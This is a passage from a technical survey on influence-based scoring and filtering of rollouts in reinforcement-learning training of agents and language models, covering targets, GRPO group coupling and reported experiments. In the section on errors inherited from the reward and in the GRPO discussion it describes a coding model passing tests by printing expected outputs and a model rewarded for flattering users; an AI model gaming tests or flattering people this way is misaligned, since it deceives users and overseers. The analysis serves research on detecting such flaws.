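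Shu and colleagues report 0.12 seconds per response for the loss, the backward pass and the inner product, so scoring their buffer of 512 responses takes about a minute. This is about 14 times slower per response than in the toxicity experiment, where the figure works out at about 8 milliseconds. The two aren't directly comparable, because Shu and colleagues scored chains of reasoning and Hu and colleagues scored short continuations. Still, early in training, scoring made Shu and colleagues' rounds slower than those of ordinary PPO. All of these figures are for plain gradient products at the starting parameters, without the curvature terms or the full correction for Adam.

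### In what sense the contribution is well defined

The contribution $C(z)$ is well defined because it can be determined by deleting the record and rerunning the round. If the starting parameters, optimizer state, buffer and minibatch order have been saved, the answer will be the same each time apart from small numerical noise. Updates in a FrozenLake round take about 2 seconds, so testing all 2,048 records would take a little over an hour. For one ordinary PPO round of the toxicity experiment, 256 reruns at 86 seconds each would take about six hours. Rerunning the round for a sample of records is therefore practical.

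The scores that people compute in practice are a different quantity. With one SGD step and a fixed divisor, the gradient product is a first-order estimate of what deleting the record would do, as the worked example shows. In that case, Hu and colleagues concede too much when they say their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, a criticism Liu and colleagues make of gradient products in general. Over many steps, $E(z)$ is the first-order estimate of deletion, while $I(z)$ divides up the change that took place and doesn't correspond to any particular deletion. The starting-parameter score $I_0(z)$ is even further from a deletion estimate, since it describes only the first step of a round that may have hundreds.

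## Choosing the unit to score and the target to score it against

Computing influence scores requires choosing how much data counts as one record and which quantity to use as the target. These choices can change the sign of a rollout's score.

### The unit

Hu and colleagues score single state-action steps in control tasks and whole responses in language models. Shu and colleagues also score whole responses. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stretch of an episode as the unit in PPO and a single response in GRPO. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole problem by averaging the gradients of the responses to it. Liu and colleagues score each use of a step in a minibatch separately, so a step gets ten scores if the optimizer makes ten passes over the buffer.

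Gradient products are additive, so an episode's score is the sum of its steps' scores if all of them use the same parameters. Suppose three steps score $+0.5$, $+0.4$ and $-0.6$. The episode scores $+0.3$, so filtering by episode keeps the harmful step. If the last step scored $-1.0$ instead, the episode would score $-0.1$, and filtering would discard the two helpful steps.

Step scores also have a weakness, because they separate actions that only work together. If an agent must pick up a key before it can open a door, the two actions get separate scores although neither is worth much alone. Jia and colleagues argue that step-level methods can miss the effect of a whole trajectory. Their method learned faster than Hu and colleagues' step-level filtering on two grid-navigation games, but the methods also differ in when they compute the scores and how many records they drop, so the comparison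 doesn't isolate the effect of the unit.

For language models, the main information lost by scoring whole responses is at the token level. The score can't show which few tokens mattered, and the other tokens can outweigh them. Suppose one token in a 200-token response has a product of $+3$ with the target's gradient, while the other 199 have products that scatter around zero with a typical size of 0.5. Those 199 products typically sum to about 7 in either direction, so the response can easily have a negative score.

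In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used GRPO to reinforce one nonsense word as the answer to another. The gradient of the word's own tokens pointed toward the target in all three training runs, while the results of scoring whole responses varied from run to run. Nautiyal therefore suggests scoring the tokens that carry a behaviour. This may help less with a trait such as sycophancy, which can be spread across an entire response.

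GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so token scores can show which tokens changed the target's value but not which ones contributed to the reward.

### Targets for an action and for the return

The simplest target is the log-probability of one action in one state:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

A positive score means the record made this action more likely in this state, whether or not the action was good. Hu and colleagues used this target to study how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Each score applies only to the chosen action and state, so a record that makes braking more likely in one traffic situation may make it less likely in another.

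To find out which records help the agent earn more reward, one would ideally use the expected return as the target. Hu and colleagues give two reasons why this is difficult. The states an agent visits depend on its policy, so no fixed test set exists, and raw returns vary so much from episode to episode that the scores would be noisy. They use a substitute:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim \pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

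A reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ supplies states and actions, and $\hat A^{\text{ref}}$ is the estimated advantage of each action. The data and advantages stay fixed while $\theta$ varies. The target rises when better-than-average actions become more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely. A positive score means the record pushed the policy toward a higher target value.

Liu and colleagues proved that this substitute tracks the true expected return for small parameter changes around the reference policy, provided the advantages are exact and the data match the states that policy visits. For larger changes, the two can diverge. For example, suppose an action in a single state has probability 0.01 and advantage $-0.1$. If its probability falls to 0.0001 and the difference goes to an action with zero advantage, the expected return rises by about 0.001. The substitute rises by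 $0.01 \times 0.1 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.0046, and would keep rising without limit as the probability approached zero. The substitute can therefore overstate the value of suppressing an action that is already rare.

### Why language models needed a sequence-level target

Hu and colleagues' toxicity experiment had two sources of reward. A reward model graded the finished text, and a penalty applied at every token for moving away from the original model. The ordinary return target includes both, because each token's advantage combines the final grade with the penalties at that token and later ones. For this experiment they introduced a target based on the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

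$$f^{\text{seq}}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat A^{\text{ref}}_{\text{last}}(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens, and $\hat A^{\text{ref}}_{\text{last}}$ is the advantage at the last token, where the reward model assigns its grade. A positive score means the record raised the probability of responses whose final reward was better than the value function predicted.

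Filtering stayed clearly ahead of standard PPO only with the sequence-level target. With the ordinary return target, filtering improved the model faster at first, but progress soon stopped and the model ended at about the level of standard PPO. These results are averages over three runs.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the two reward sources and to the reward model grading whole responses. This is plausible because, under the ordinary target, a record could score well by keeping the text close to the original model's without making it less toxic. But the two targets differ both in the advantage they use and in whether they weight all tokens equally, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

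The last-token advantage is the final reward minus the value function's prediction from nearly the whole text. If that prediction were very accurate, the advantage would be close to zero for every response, good or bad. As a target, it therefore gives the most weight to responses that the value function misjudged, which aren't necessarily the best and worst ones.

### The buffer as its own yardstick

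The return target needs a reference policy and data from it. Hu and colleagues use the policy at the start of the round and the rollout buffer itself, which saves them from collecting more data. The target's gradient at the starting parameters is then the average policy gradient of the buffer, and the score becomes

$$I_0(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\langle g_i,\, g_z \big\rangle.$$

A record gets a positive score if its gradient aligns with the buffer's average gradient, and a negative score if it opposes it. Both gradients depend on the advantages, so the same advantages that may be wrong also determine which records count as harmful.

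The four-record example from the previous section shows how one wrong advantage can reverse the signs of other records' scores. The gradients were $+0.5$, $-0.25$, $+0.5$ and $-0.4$, with an average of $+0.0875$, so the first and third records got positive scores. If the third record's advantage should have been $+0.2$ instead of $-1$, its gradient should have been $-0.1$ and the average $-0.0625$. The other three records' scores would then all have had the opposite sign.

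Hu and colleagues reply that errors in individual records largely average out over a buffer. They argue that if PPO is improving the policy, the average direction must be reasonably good, and filtering removes records that work against it. They found some support for this in FrozenLake, which is small enough that they could estimate the true advantages through repeated play. Many of the records with the most negative scores had advantages of the wrong sign.

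They also recorded a failure in round 9 of their driving task, when standard PPO's performance dipped. Filtering that round's buffer and repeating the updates produced a worse policy than training on the full buffer. They accept that the scores can become unreliable when PPO fails to improve, but expect a net benefit over a run as long as performance generally improves.

This defence works for independent errors, but errors in a value function often aren't independent. If the function underestimates the value of one part of a maze, many steps there will look better than they are, and averaging them won't remove the shared error. The few records with correct advantages could then receive negative scores. Filtering against the buffer's own average is therefore most reliable when training is already going fairly well.

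A second problem is that each record forms part of the average used to judge it. The sum above includes $\langle g_z, g_z\rangle/n$, which is never negative. A record with a large gradient can therefore keep a positive score even if it conflicts with the others taken together, an effect Jia and colleagues call "self-protection". This happens to the third record in the example, whose score of $0.5 \times 0.0875 = 0.04375$ is the sum of 0.0625 from its own gradient and $-0.01875$ from the other three. Leaving each record out of its own reference average removes this effect, but not the errors that records share.

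Using a different policy for reference can also help. In their method for scoring several rounds together, Liu and colleagues tried two references, the buffer from the start of the period and fresh rollouts from the policy at its end. The fresh rollouts led to higher final returns on both simulated robots tested, but they still depended on the same reward and on a learned value function.

### Targets from a validation set

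Shu and colleagues' method, Influence-Guided PPO (I-PPO), takes its target from outside the buffer. They use a validation set of problems with human-preferred solutions, including the reasoning steps, and compute the supervised loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_i^{\text{val}} \mid x_i^{\text{val}}\big).$$

The target direction is the gradient of this loss, and a positive score means that training on the response would also make the human-preferred solutions more likely.

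This target can reveal flaws that a reward for the final answer misses. Shu and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for faulty reasoning, such as nonsensical steps or skipped calculations, in responses with correct answers, and found it more often in those with negative scores. But the target measures the probability of particular texts, so a sound solution in an unusual style could also score badly. In a separate analysis, features linked to explicit, step-by-step arithmetic were typical of responses with positive scores, which could reflect either better reasoning or a closer resemblance to the validation solutions.

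Yang and colleagues need only validation problems with trusted answers. They have the current model attempt each problem several times, grade the attempts, and use the average policy gradient as the target direction. A positive score means training on a problem should raise the model's expected accuracy on the validation set. A validation problem that the model always solves or always fails contributes no gradient, while a written solution to it still would.

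One of their experiments bears on circularity. They replaced the rewards for half of the training problems with random ones and had each method select problems for training. At the start, 17.8% of the problems selected by their method, which uses an outside reference, had random rewards, compared with 33.5% for a method that compares training problems only with one another. After 100 steps, the figures were 29.9% and 47.5%, while random selection would give 50%. Their method was clearly better at avoiding bad rewards, although its selections also got worse during training.

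A validation set can be small, but it has to represent the intended task. On an arithmetic game, Yang and colleagues reached 32.7% accuracy with ten validation problems and 34.0% with a hundred, compared with 10.4% for random selection. They warn that their method would select the wrong problems if the validation set contained general-knowledge questions and the test was competition mathematics.

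### Errors inherited from the reward

Errors in the reward carry over to any return target. Suppose a coding model earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests, and one response passes by printing the expected outputs without solving the problem. Its advantage is positive, so the return target rises when such responses become more likely. The response will usually count as helpful, and so will others that use the same trick, since their gradients are similar. A real attempt at the problem that fails one test may get a negative score. Filtering on these scores could then make the model learn the trick faster.

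Neither better advantage estimates nor a larger buffer would solve this, because the response really does earn more than average under the given reward. In the toxicity experiment, Hu and colleagues evaluated the final model with a different toxicity detector from the one that supplied the reward. This can show whether the improvement holds beyond the first detector, but it doesn't correct the scores of individual responses.

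The policy-gradient target in *GradAlign* is more exposed to reward hacking than the supervised target in I-PPO, which uses human-written solutions that don't depend on the reward. Yang and colleagues corrupted only the training rewards. If a model can also fool the grader on the validation problems, the target will favor the same trick.

### Building a target for a trait

None of these targets measures a trait such as sycophancy. A simple target that does is the average log-probability per token of a set of responses that show the trait, which *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses for behaviours in general. But sycophantic responses are also in English, answer the question and follow a familiar format, so a record may score highly because it supports one of these features rather than sycophancy. *Under the Influence* gives this as a reason for comparing each example with a counterpart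 that lacks the property of interest.

For a trait, one can sample several responses to each prompt and pick one that shows the trait, $y^+$, and one that doesn't, $y^-$. With $M$ such pairs, the target is

$$f^{\text{trait}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_m^+ \mid x_m)}{T_m^+} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_m^- \mid x_m)}{T_m^-}\right],$$

where $T_m^+$ and $T_m^-$ are the numbers of tokens in the two responses. Dividing by length keeps long responses from dominating. A positive score means that the record made the responses with the trait more likely relative to those without it.

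Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used grades instead of pairs. They studied models that became broadly misaligned after supervised training on harmful advice. For each of 44 questions, they sampled ten responses, had another model grade their alignment, and subtracted the question's average grade. They then weighted each response's gradient by its centred grade. If four responses have trait grades of 8, 6, 1 and 1, the average is 4 and the weights are $+4$, $+2$, $-3$ and $-3$. The weights add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all four responses share cancels out. This has the same form as the return target, with the trait grade in place of the reward.

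The scores identified examples that affected the model's behavior. One model gave misaligned responses about 45% of the time after training on bad career advice. Retraining without the highest-scoring 20% of examples reduced this to about 40%, while retraining without the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% changed little. The targets also carried over reasonably well between different types of question, which is important for a trait that should show across many prompts.

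Contrast removes only what the two sets of responses have in common. If the sycophantic responses are also longer, warmer or less accurate, the target partly measures those differences. Nautiyal used pairs of sentences that were identical except for one word, but sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses rarely differ by only one word. One can match the responses for length and accuracy, and also for their probability under the policy, since fluent text could otherwise score as sycophantic. Nautiyal also found that a target can mislead if the behaviour appears outside the context in which the model normally produces it.

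The part of the response that the target covers also matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared several targets on queries with a planted trigger. With the same gradient-similarity method, a target based on the loss over the full response scored 0.092, slightly worse than random ranking at 0.105. A target based only on the answer's logit, the model's raw score for that answer, scored 0.221. If a trait shows mainly in a short judgement, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken claim, contrasting only the judgement's tokens may work better.

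The target in *Concept Influence* (2026) is how strongly a test input activates a concept vector, a direction in the model's internal activity associated with the trait. This target doesn't depend on specific wording, but a positive score means only that the record strengthened the activation, which may or may not change what the model writes.

A target based on log-probabilities also does not measure how often the trait occurs. Suppose the log-probability per token falls from $-1.0$ to $-1.2$ for responses with the trait and from $-1.0$ to $-1.5$ for those without it. The target rises by 0.3, although both sets of responses have become less likely. The model may have moved to new responses that are more sycophantic than either set, or less. Sampling again and grading the new responses would show which, but a target built from those responses would produce scores that are not directly comparable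 with the old ones.

Early in training, the policy may not produce any responses with the trait. One can write some or take them from a later version of the model, but the current policy would assign them low probability, which brings back the problem of fluency. Some traits may also not come from identifiable records. *Under the Influence* limits its tests to properties that specific training examples carry, and excludes those that emerge from interactions between examples. If a model becomes sycophantic because thousands of responses each favour agreement slightly, each response's score may be too small to distinguish from noise, even with a well-built target.

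## Scoring rollouts in GRPO, where they are graded as a group

The influence scores derived so far assume that deleting one record leaves the other gradients unchanged. This is a reasonable simplification in PPO, but in GRPO deleting one response can change the advantages, and so the gradients, of all the others in its group.

### Two ways to remove a response

In the earlier group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about $+1.73$ for the right answer and $-0.58$ for each wrong one. After removing a response, one can either keep the other advantages unchanged or recompute them from the remaining rewards.

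| Response removed | Old advantages kept | Advantages recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | $-0.58,\ -0.58,\ -0.58$ | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ |
| One wrong answer | $+1.73,\ -0.58,\ -0.58$ | $+1.41,\ -0.71,\ -0.71$ |

Removing the only correct rollout from a group of four leaves three equal rewards, so recomputing the advantages makes the group's gradient zero. Keeping the old advantages instead leaves three negative advantages with no positive one to balance them.

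Keeping the old advantages when removing a response measures what the response's own gradient contributed to the actual update. This is the contribution $C(z)$ defined earlier, which the gradient product estimates. Recomputing the advantages without the response measures how the update would have differed if the policy had never sampled it, including the response's effect on the baseline for the rest of the group.

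Removing a response and keeping the old advantages can give its contribution the opposite sign from removing it and recomputing them. Let $q_i$ be the dot product of the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability with the target's gradient. Suppose a group has one right answer, with advantage $1.73$ and $q_i = 1$, and three wrong ones, each with advantage $-0.58$ and $q_i = 2$. Leaving out constant factors, the group's effect on the target is $1.73 \times 1 - 3 \times 0.58 \times 2 = -1.73$. Without the right answer, the effect is $-3.46$ if the old advantages are kept, so the right answer contributed $+1.73$. If the advantages are recomputed, the effect is zero because the remaining rewards are equal, so the right answer contributed $-1.73$. The right answer's own gradient raised the target, but its reward also made the other three responses worse than average, and making them less likely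 lowered the target by twice as much.

Getting both answers takes little extra computation. At the starting parameters, $q_i$ doesn't depend on the rewards, so both answers need only one product per response and some arithmetic on the advantages.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula that makes the coupling explicit. For a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, they proved that the gradient is an average over all pairs of responses:

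$$\hat g = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j} \frac{1}{2}\,(R_i - R_j)(u_i - u_j).$$

Removing a response and recomputing deletes every pair that contains it. In the example, the rewards differ in three of the six pairs, and all three include the right answer. A pair contributes only because its two responses earned different rewards, so any rule for dividing its contribution between them is partly a convention.

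For training, some evidence favours recomputing. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, generate many responses per prompt and train only on the subset whose rewards vary most. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics using 16 of every 64 responses. The model was more accurate when they computed the advantages after choosing the subset rather than before. They suspect this is because the advantages in each update then add up to zero.

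*Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old advantages and corrects for the deletions differently. It deletes responses with small advantages at random, with a known probability, and reweights the rest so that the expected gradient stays the same. This suits someone who wants the original update with less computation, whereas influence-based filtering aims to change the update.

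### Groups with equal rewards

When every response in a group gets the same reward, every difference in the pair formula is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the gradient. A penalty for moving away from a reference model can still contribute a gradient. Each response's influence score from its reward is therefore zero, whatever the target. Four excellent solutions get the same score as four hopeless ones, so a zero score can't be used to judge quality.

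Such groups become common as a model improves. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, about 43% of its groups of eight will contain only right answers.

A finer reward restores the gradient but can exaggerate small differences. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, adds a small bonus for the quality of each attempt. Dividing by the standard deviation would largely cancel the effect of keeping the bonus small, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. If four right answers earn 1.01, 1, 1 and 1, their advantages are $+1.73$, $-0.58$, $-0.58$ and $-0.58$, the same as for one right answer and three wrong ones. Influence scores from this group could be large even though the responses hardly differ in quality. *Prism-GRPO* therefore subtracts a baseline without dividing.

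### Dynamic Trajectory Valuation

Jia and colleagues propose a method called Dynamic Trajectory Valuation (DTV), which needs no separate target. They assume that most of the gradients in a minibatch together point in a useful direction, so a record whose gradient opposes the average is harmful to the current step. For $b$ records with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_b$, the score is

$$\mathrm{DTV}(z_j) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = \underbrace{\frac{\|g_j\|^2}{b}}_{\text{self-term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}_{\text{cross-term}}.$$

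The optimizer skips every record with a negative score, so there is no filtering rate to choose.

Hu and colleagues obtain this formula when they use the rollout buffer as its own reference. The main change is which records are averaged. In GRPO, Jia and colleagues compare each response only with the four or eight responses to the same prompt. They compute the advantages from the full group and do not recompute them after filtering, so a filtered group can be left with only negative advantages.

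The self-term causes the self-protection described earlier. For example, four one-dimensional gradients of $+1$, $+1$, $+1$ and $-4$ have an average of $-0.25$. The outlier therefore scores $+1$ and the other three score $-0.25$ each, so the filter keeps only the outlier.

GRPO can easily produce large differences in gradient size. In a group of 64 with a single right answer, that answer has an advantage of about 7.9 and each wrong one about $-0.13$. But a large gradient doesn't by itself mean that a response is bad. *CPPO* (2025) describes training only on the responses with the largest absolute advantages, and accuracy improved as the method discarded more of the others.

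Jia and colleagues' leave-one-out variant, DTV-Loo, removes the self-term:

$$\mathrm{DTV\text{-}Loo}(z_j) = \frac{1}{b-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle g_i, g_j\rangle.$$

With this variant, the outlier in the example now scores $-4$, and the filter correctly drops it. But its gradient still counts in the average for the other three records, so they score $-0.67$ each and the filter drops them too.

### Why good responses can look like outliers

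Within a GRPO group, a negative cross-term may only reflect the contrast between right and wrong answers. Answers to the same question share much of their wording, so the gradients of their log-probabilities are often similar. Right answers have positive advantages and wrong ones have negative advantages, so their contributions push the probability of the shared wording in opposite directions.

Suppose every $u_i$ has length 1 and every pair has an inner product of $c$. The advantages in a group of $G$ add up to zero, so those of the other responses add up to $-\hat A_j$. The two scores become

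$$\mathrm{DTV}(z_j) = \frac{(1-c)\,\hat A_j^2}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{DTV\text{-}Loo}(z_j) = -\frac{c\,\hat A_j^2}{G-1}.$$

If $c$ is between 0 and 1, the original score keeps every response with a nonzero advantage, and the leave-one-out score drops every one of them.

When the similarities are less uniform, the filter can remove only the right answer. In the group with one right answer, suppose the wrong answers have an inner product of 0.8 with one another and 0.5 with the right one. The leave-one-out score is then $-0.5$ for the right answer and about $+0.01$ for each wrong answer. The filter therefore removes the right answer and trains only on the three wrong ones, which have negative advantages. With the self-term included, the right answer scores $+0.375$ and the filter keeps it.

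In one of Jia and colleagues' two GRPO experiments, if every response in a group had a negative leave-one-out score, the code restored the highest-scoring one so that the group would not be empty. In the other, a group could lose all its responses.

### Results in GRPO and PPO

In the first GRPO experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They ran each method five times, using four prompts with four responses each per update. As controls, they removed responses either at random or by lowest advantage. They also tested two methods that select whole prompts, LearnAlign and the GradAlign method of Yang and colleagues. Prompt selection, which *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* also studies, determines which problems to train on and leaves each group of responses intact.

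In a second condition, they reversed the order of the rewards in about a fifth of the groups, so that the best response received the lowest reward. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | Clean rewards | 20% of groups reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 47.3 ± 0.9 |
| Random removal, 5% | 52.1 ± 3.4 | 41.0 ± 20.3 |
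| Random removal, 10% | 45.1 ± 11.8 | 51.3 ± 4.3 |
| Lowest advantages removed, 5% | 45.2 ± 21.0 | 44.4 ± 16.9 |
| Lowest advantages removed, 10% | 49.7 ± 11.3 | 37.8 ± 19.8 |
| LearnAlign | 50.1 ± 1.7 | 48.6 ± 0.7 |
| GradAlign | 48.8 ± 0.4 | 47.8 ± 0.6 |
| DTV | 54.8 ± 0.8 | 54.1 ± 1.4 |
| DTV-Loo | 54.2 ± 1.4 | 52.3 ± 1.0 |

DTV did best in both conditions, by a margin that was large compared with its variation between runs. But ordinary GRPO was a weak baseline, since it gained only about one percentage point from training, even with clean rewards.

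The controls that removed single responses were unstable, with a standard deviation of 21 points around a mean of 45, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. One possible reason is that these controls also kept the old advantages and so trained on unbalanced groups, whereas prompt selection keeps each group whole. But DTV breaks up groups too, and its results were steady, so imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the controls with recomputed advantages would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of responses.

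The reversed rewards are a poor test of whether DTV detects bad data. Each score multiplies two gradients from the same group, so flipping the sign of every advantage leaves all the scores unchanged. If two responses earned a high reward and two a low one, reversing the rewards flips every advantage, and the filter makes the same choices as it would with the correct rewards. Reversing the rewards lowered ordinary GRPO's result by 1.0 points, DTV's by 0.7 and DTV-Loo's by 1.8. Consistent with this explanation, DTV's lead over ordinary GRPO was about as large with clean rewards as with reversed ones, so it probably comes from something other than catching the reversed groups.

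The second experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each. Of the 480 attempts, 51 were correct before training, 51 after ordinary GRPO, 44 after DTV and 64 after DTV-Loo. DTV had done better than DTV-Loo on GSM8K. Each method had only one run, so these differences could be due to chance. Scoring also lengthened training from about 120–144 hours to 168–192.

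The PPO experiments used the two grid-navigation games mentioned earlier, with five runs per method. In the easier game, DTV-Loo learned fastest, but all the methods ended with similar returns. In the harder one, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, both DTV variants approached the maximum return and stayed clearly ahead of ordinary PPO and Hu and colleagues' step-level filtering.

### When most of the batch shares a flaw

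If most of the gradients in a batch push toward a flaw, the filter removes the records that oppose it, with or without the self-term.

Jia and colleagues did not test this case. In GRPO they reversed at most 20% of the groups because, they argue, reversing 40% would distort the training signal too much. They did test 40% corruption with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of fresh rollouts. With 40% of the pairs corrupted, a model trained in the ordinary way picked the preferred response in 43.0% of clean test pairs. DTV raised this to 44.1% and DTV-Loo to 52.0%. A filter that removed the 10% of pairs with the lowest reward margins reached 48.6%.

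DTV-Loo therefore worked well when a large minority of the data was bad. This result doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, because the DPO reference averaged over many different prompts. The gain also didn't extend to every other test. On a separate benchmark of how precisely responses follow instructions, the model trained with DTV-Loo scored 45.6%, while the model trained without filtering scored 56.4%.

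A flawed reward in GRPO can leave no opposing gradients. Suppose six of eight responses flatter the user and earn a reward of 1, while the two honest ones earn 0. The flattering responses get advantages of $+0.58$ and the honest ones $-1.73$. All eight gradients push toward flattery, because the update reinforces the flattering responses and penalizes the honest ones. DTV therefore gives no reason to remove any of the eight responses.

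The majority can also mislead even when the reward is correct. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) points out that similar responses produce highly correlated gradients, which gives common reasoning patterns extra weight. A correct but unusual solution could get a negative score because its gradient differs from those of common solutions.

### Removing successes that are already likely

*GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes some responses that DTV would tend to keep, successful ones that the policy already produces often, to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy measures how varied a policy's responses are. When it collapses, the model keeps sampling the same few solutions and has little chance of finding new ones.

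For response $i$, let $s_i = -\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)$ be its surprisal, which is low for a likely response. Its estimated effect on entropy is

$$h_i = \frac{\hat A_i}{G}\,(s_i - H),$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy for the prompt, estimated by the average surprisal in the group. This is an influence score with entropy as the target. Deng, Yan and colleagues derive it for an idealized update that changes the probabilities of whole responses directly, without the shared parameters of a neural network. The score is negative for a likely success and for an unlikely failure, since reinforcing the first and suppressing the second both make the policy less varied.

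The method removes the responses with the most negative scores until the remaining scores no longer add up to a negative number. It then restores any failures it has removed. Suppose two successes have advantages of $+1$ and two failures have $-1$, with surprisals of 0.4 and 0.8 for the successes and 0.7 and 0.9 for the failures. The average surprisal is 0.7, so $G h_i$ is $-0.3$, $+0.1$, $0$ and $-0.2$. The method removes the first success and the second failure, then restores the failure. (In practice, it divides each surprisal by the length of the response.)

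The remaining advantages, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$, no longer balance. Deng, Yan and colleagues recentre them by subtracting their average, weighted by each response's probability:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{new}} = \hat A_i - \frac{\sum_{k} e^{-s_k}\hat A_k}{\sum_{k} e^{-s_k}},$$

where the sums run over the responses that remain. In the example this gives $+1.34$, $-0.66$ and $-0.66$. Recomputing from the rewards 1, 0 and 0 would give $+1.41$, $-0.71$ and $-0.71$, so recentring comes close to the second kind of removal.

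They tested the method on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, training on mathematics with eight responses per prompt. Averaged over ten benchmarks, it beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9, 2.8 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it removed about 12% of the responses in groups with unequal rewards, and entropy on held-out questions ended at about 3.6 times the level under ordinary GRPO. The strongest competing method, which penalizes changes to selected tokens, did slightly better on the two larger models, so the method tested here is about as good as existing ways of preserving entropy.

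Leaving out the recentring step gives the most informative result for attribution. Without it, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 28.8 on average, compared with 54.1 for ordinary GRPO, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 16.0, compared with 63.0. Deng, Yan and colleagues say this happens because, when the remaining advantages are negative on average, probability moves to responses that the policy never sampled, whatever their quality.

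Keeping the old advantages therefore works for explaining an update that has already happened, but it can be dangerous when filtering. The risk is probably greatest when all the removed responses have advantages of the same sign, as in *GRPODropout*. DTV can remove both successes and failures. Jia and colleagues also penalized movement away from the original model, which Deng, Yan and colleagues' baseline did not. Either difference might explain why DTV remained stable without recentring.

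## Filtering rollouts by influence in every round

If the target is a proxy for the return, dropping records with negative influence scores before the update should produce a better policy. How well this works depends on what the low-scoring records are and how many of them you drop.

### What the lowest-scoring records have in common

Hu and colleagues examined the records with the most negative scores in FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a four-by-four grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In rounds 2, 5 and 10, many of these records were moves away from the goal with a positive advantage or moves toward it with a negative one. In MiniGrid, a larger navigation task where the agent sees only the area in front of it, some of the lowest-scoring records had the same kind of error, a positive advantage for a step away from the goal.

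A value function that hasn't learned much yet can easily cause such errors. FrozenLake gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the value function assigns 0.2 to the agent's current square and 0.3 to a worse square next to it. Moving to the worse square brings no reward, but the surprise at that step is $0 + 0.99 \times 0.3 - 0.2 = +0.097$. If later steps don't cancel this, the advantage is positive and PPO makes the bad move more likely.

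To measure the errors, Hu and colleagues played the game repeatedly from each combination of state and action and averaged the results. This gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the true advantage that doesn't depend on the value function. For many of the lowest-scoring records, the PPO advantage had the opposite sign from the Monte Carlo estimate, and the two often differed greatly. They also multiplied the two estimates for each record. The product is most negative when both estimates are large and have opposite signs. It fell steadily from the top of the influence ranking to the bottom, with a strong rank correlation.

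We would expect this if most advantages in the buffer are right, because a record with the wrong sign then tends to oppose the buffer's average gradient. However, the measurement comes from one very small game, and repeated play from every state is rarely feasible in larger games.

### Dropping them for a single round

Hu and colleagues next tested whether removing these records helps. For each round of an ordinary PPO run, they took the policy from the start of the round, dropped every record with a negative score, and repeated the updates on the rest. They compared the resulting policy's test return with that of the policy trained on the full buffer. They treated each round separately, so a gain in one round did not carry over to the next. As a control, they dropped a similar number of records at random.

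Across four environments and three random seeds, dropping the records with negative scores mostly raised the return, while dropping records at random mostly lowered it. Random dropping gives the optimizer less data without improving the signal, so some loss is unsurprising. Filtering by score therefore had to make up for that loss before it could produce a gain. However, the test only measures the effect of the negative records as a group, which can be harmful on balance even if many of the records in it are not.

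### Iterative Influence-Based Filtering

Repeating this step in every round gives the algorithm that Hu and colleagues call Iterative Influence-Based Filtering (IIF). Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy collects a rollout buffer, as in ordinary PPO.
2. The algorithm scores each record at the current parameters, using the buffer itself as the reference data.
3. It ranks the records with negative scores and drops the worst $p$ percent of them.
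4. PPO makes its usual passes over the remaining records, and the updated policy collects the next buffer.

The percentage $p$ applies only to the records with negative scores. If 800 of 2,048 records have negative scores, $p = 50\%$ drops 400 records and $p = 12.5\%$ drops 100. With minibatches of 64, dropping 400 records leaves 26 minibatches per pass instead of 32, so the optimizer takes about a fifth fewer steps. Each step averages over only the kept records.

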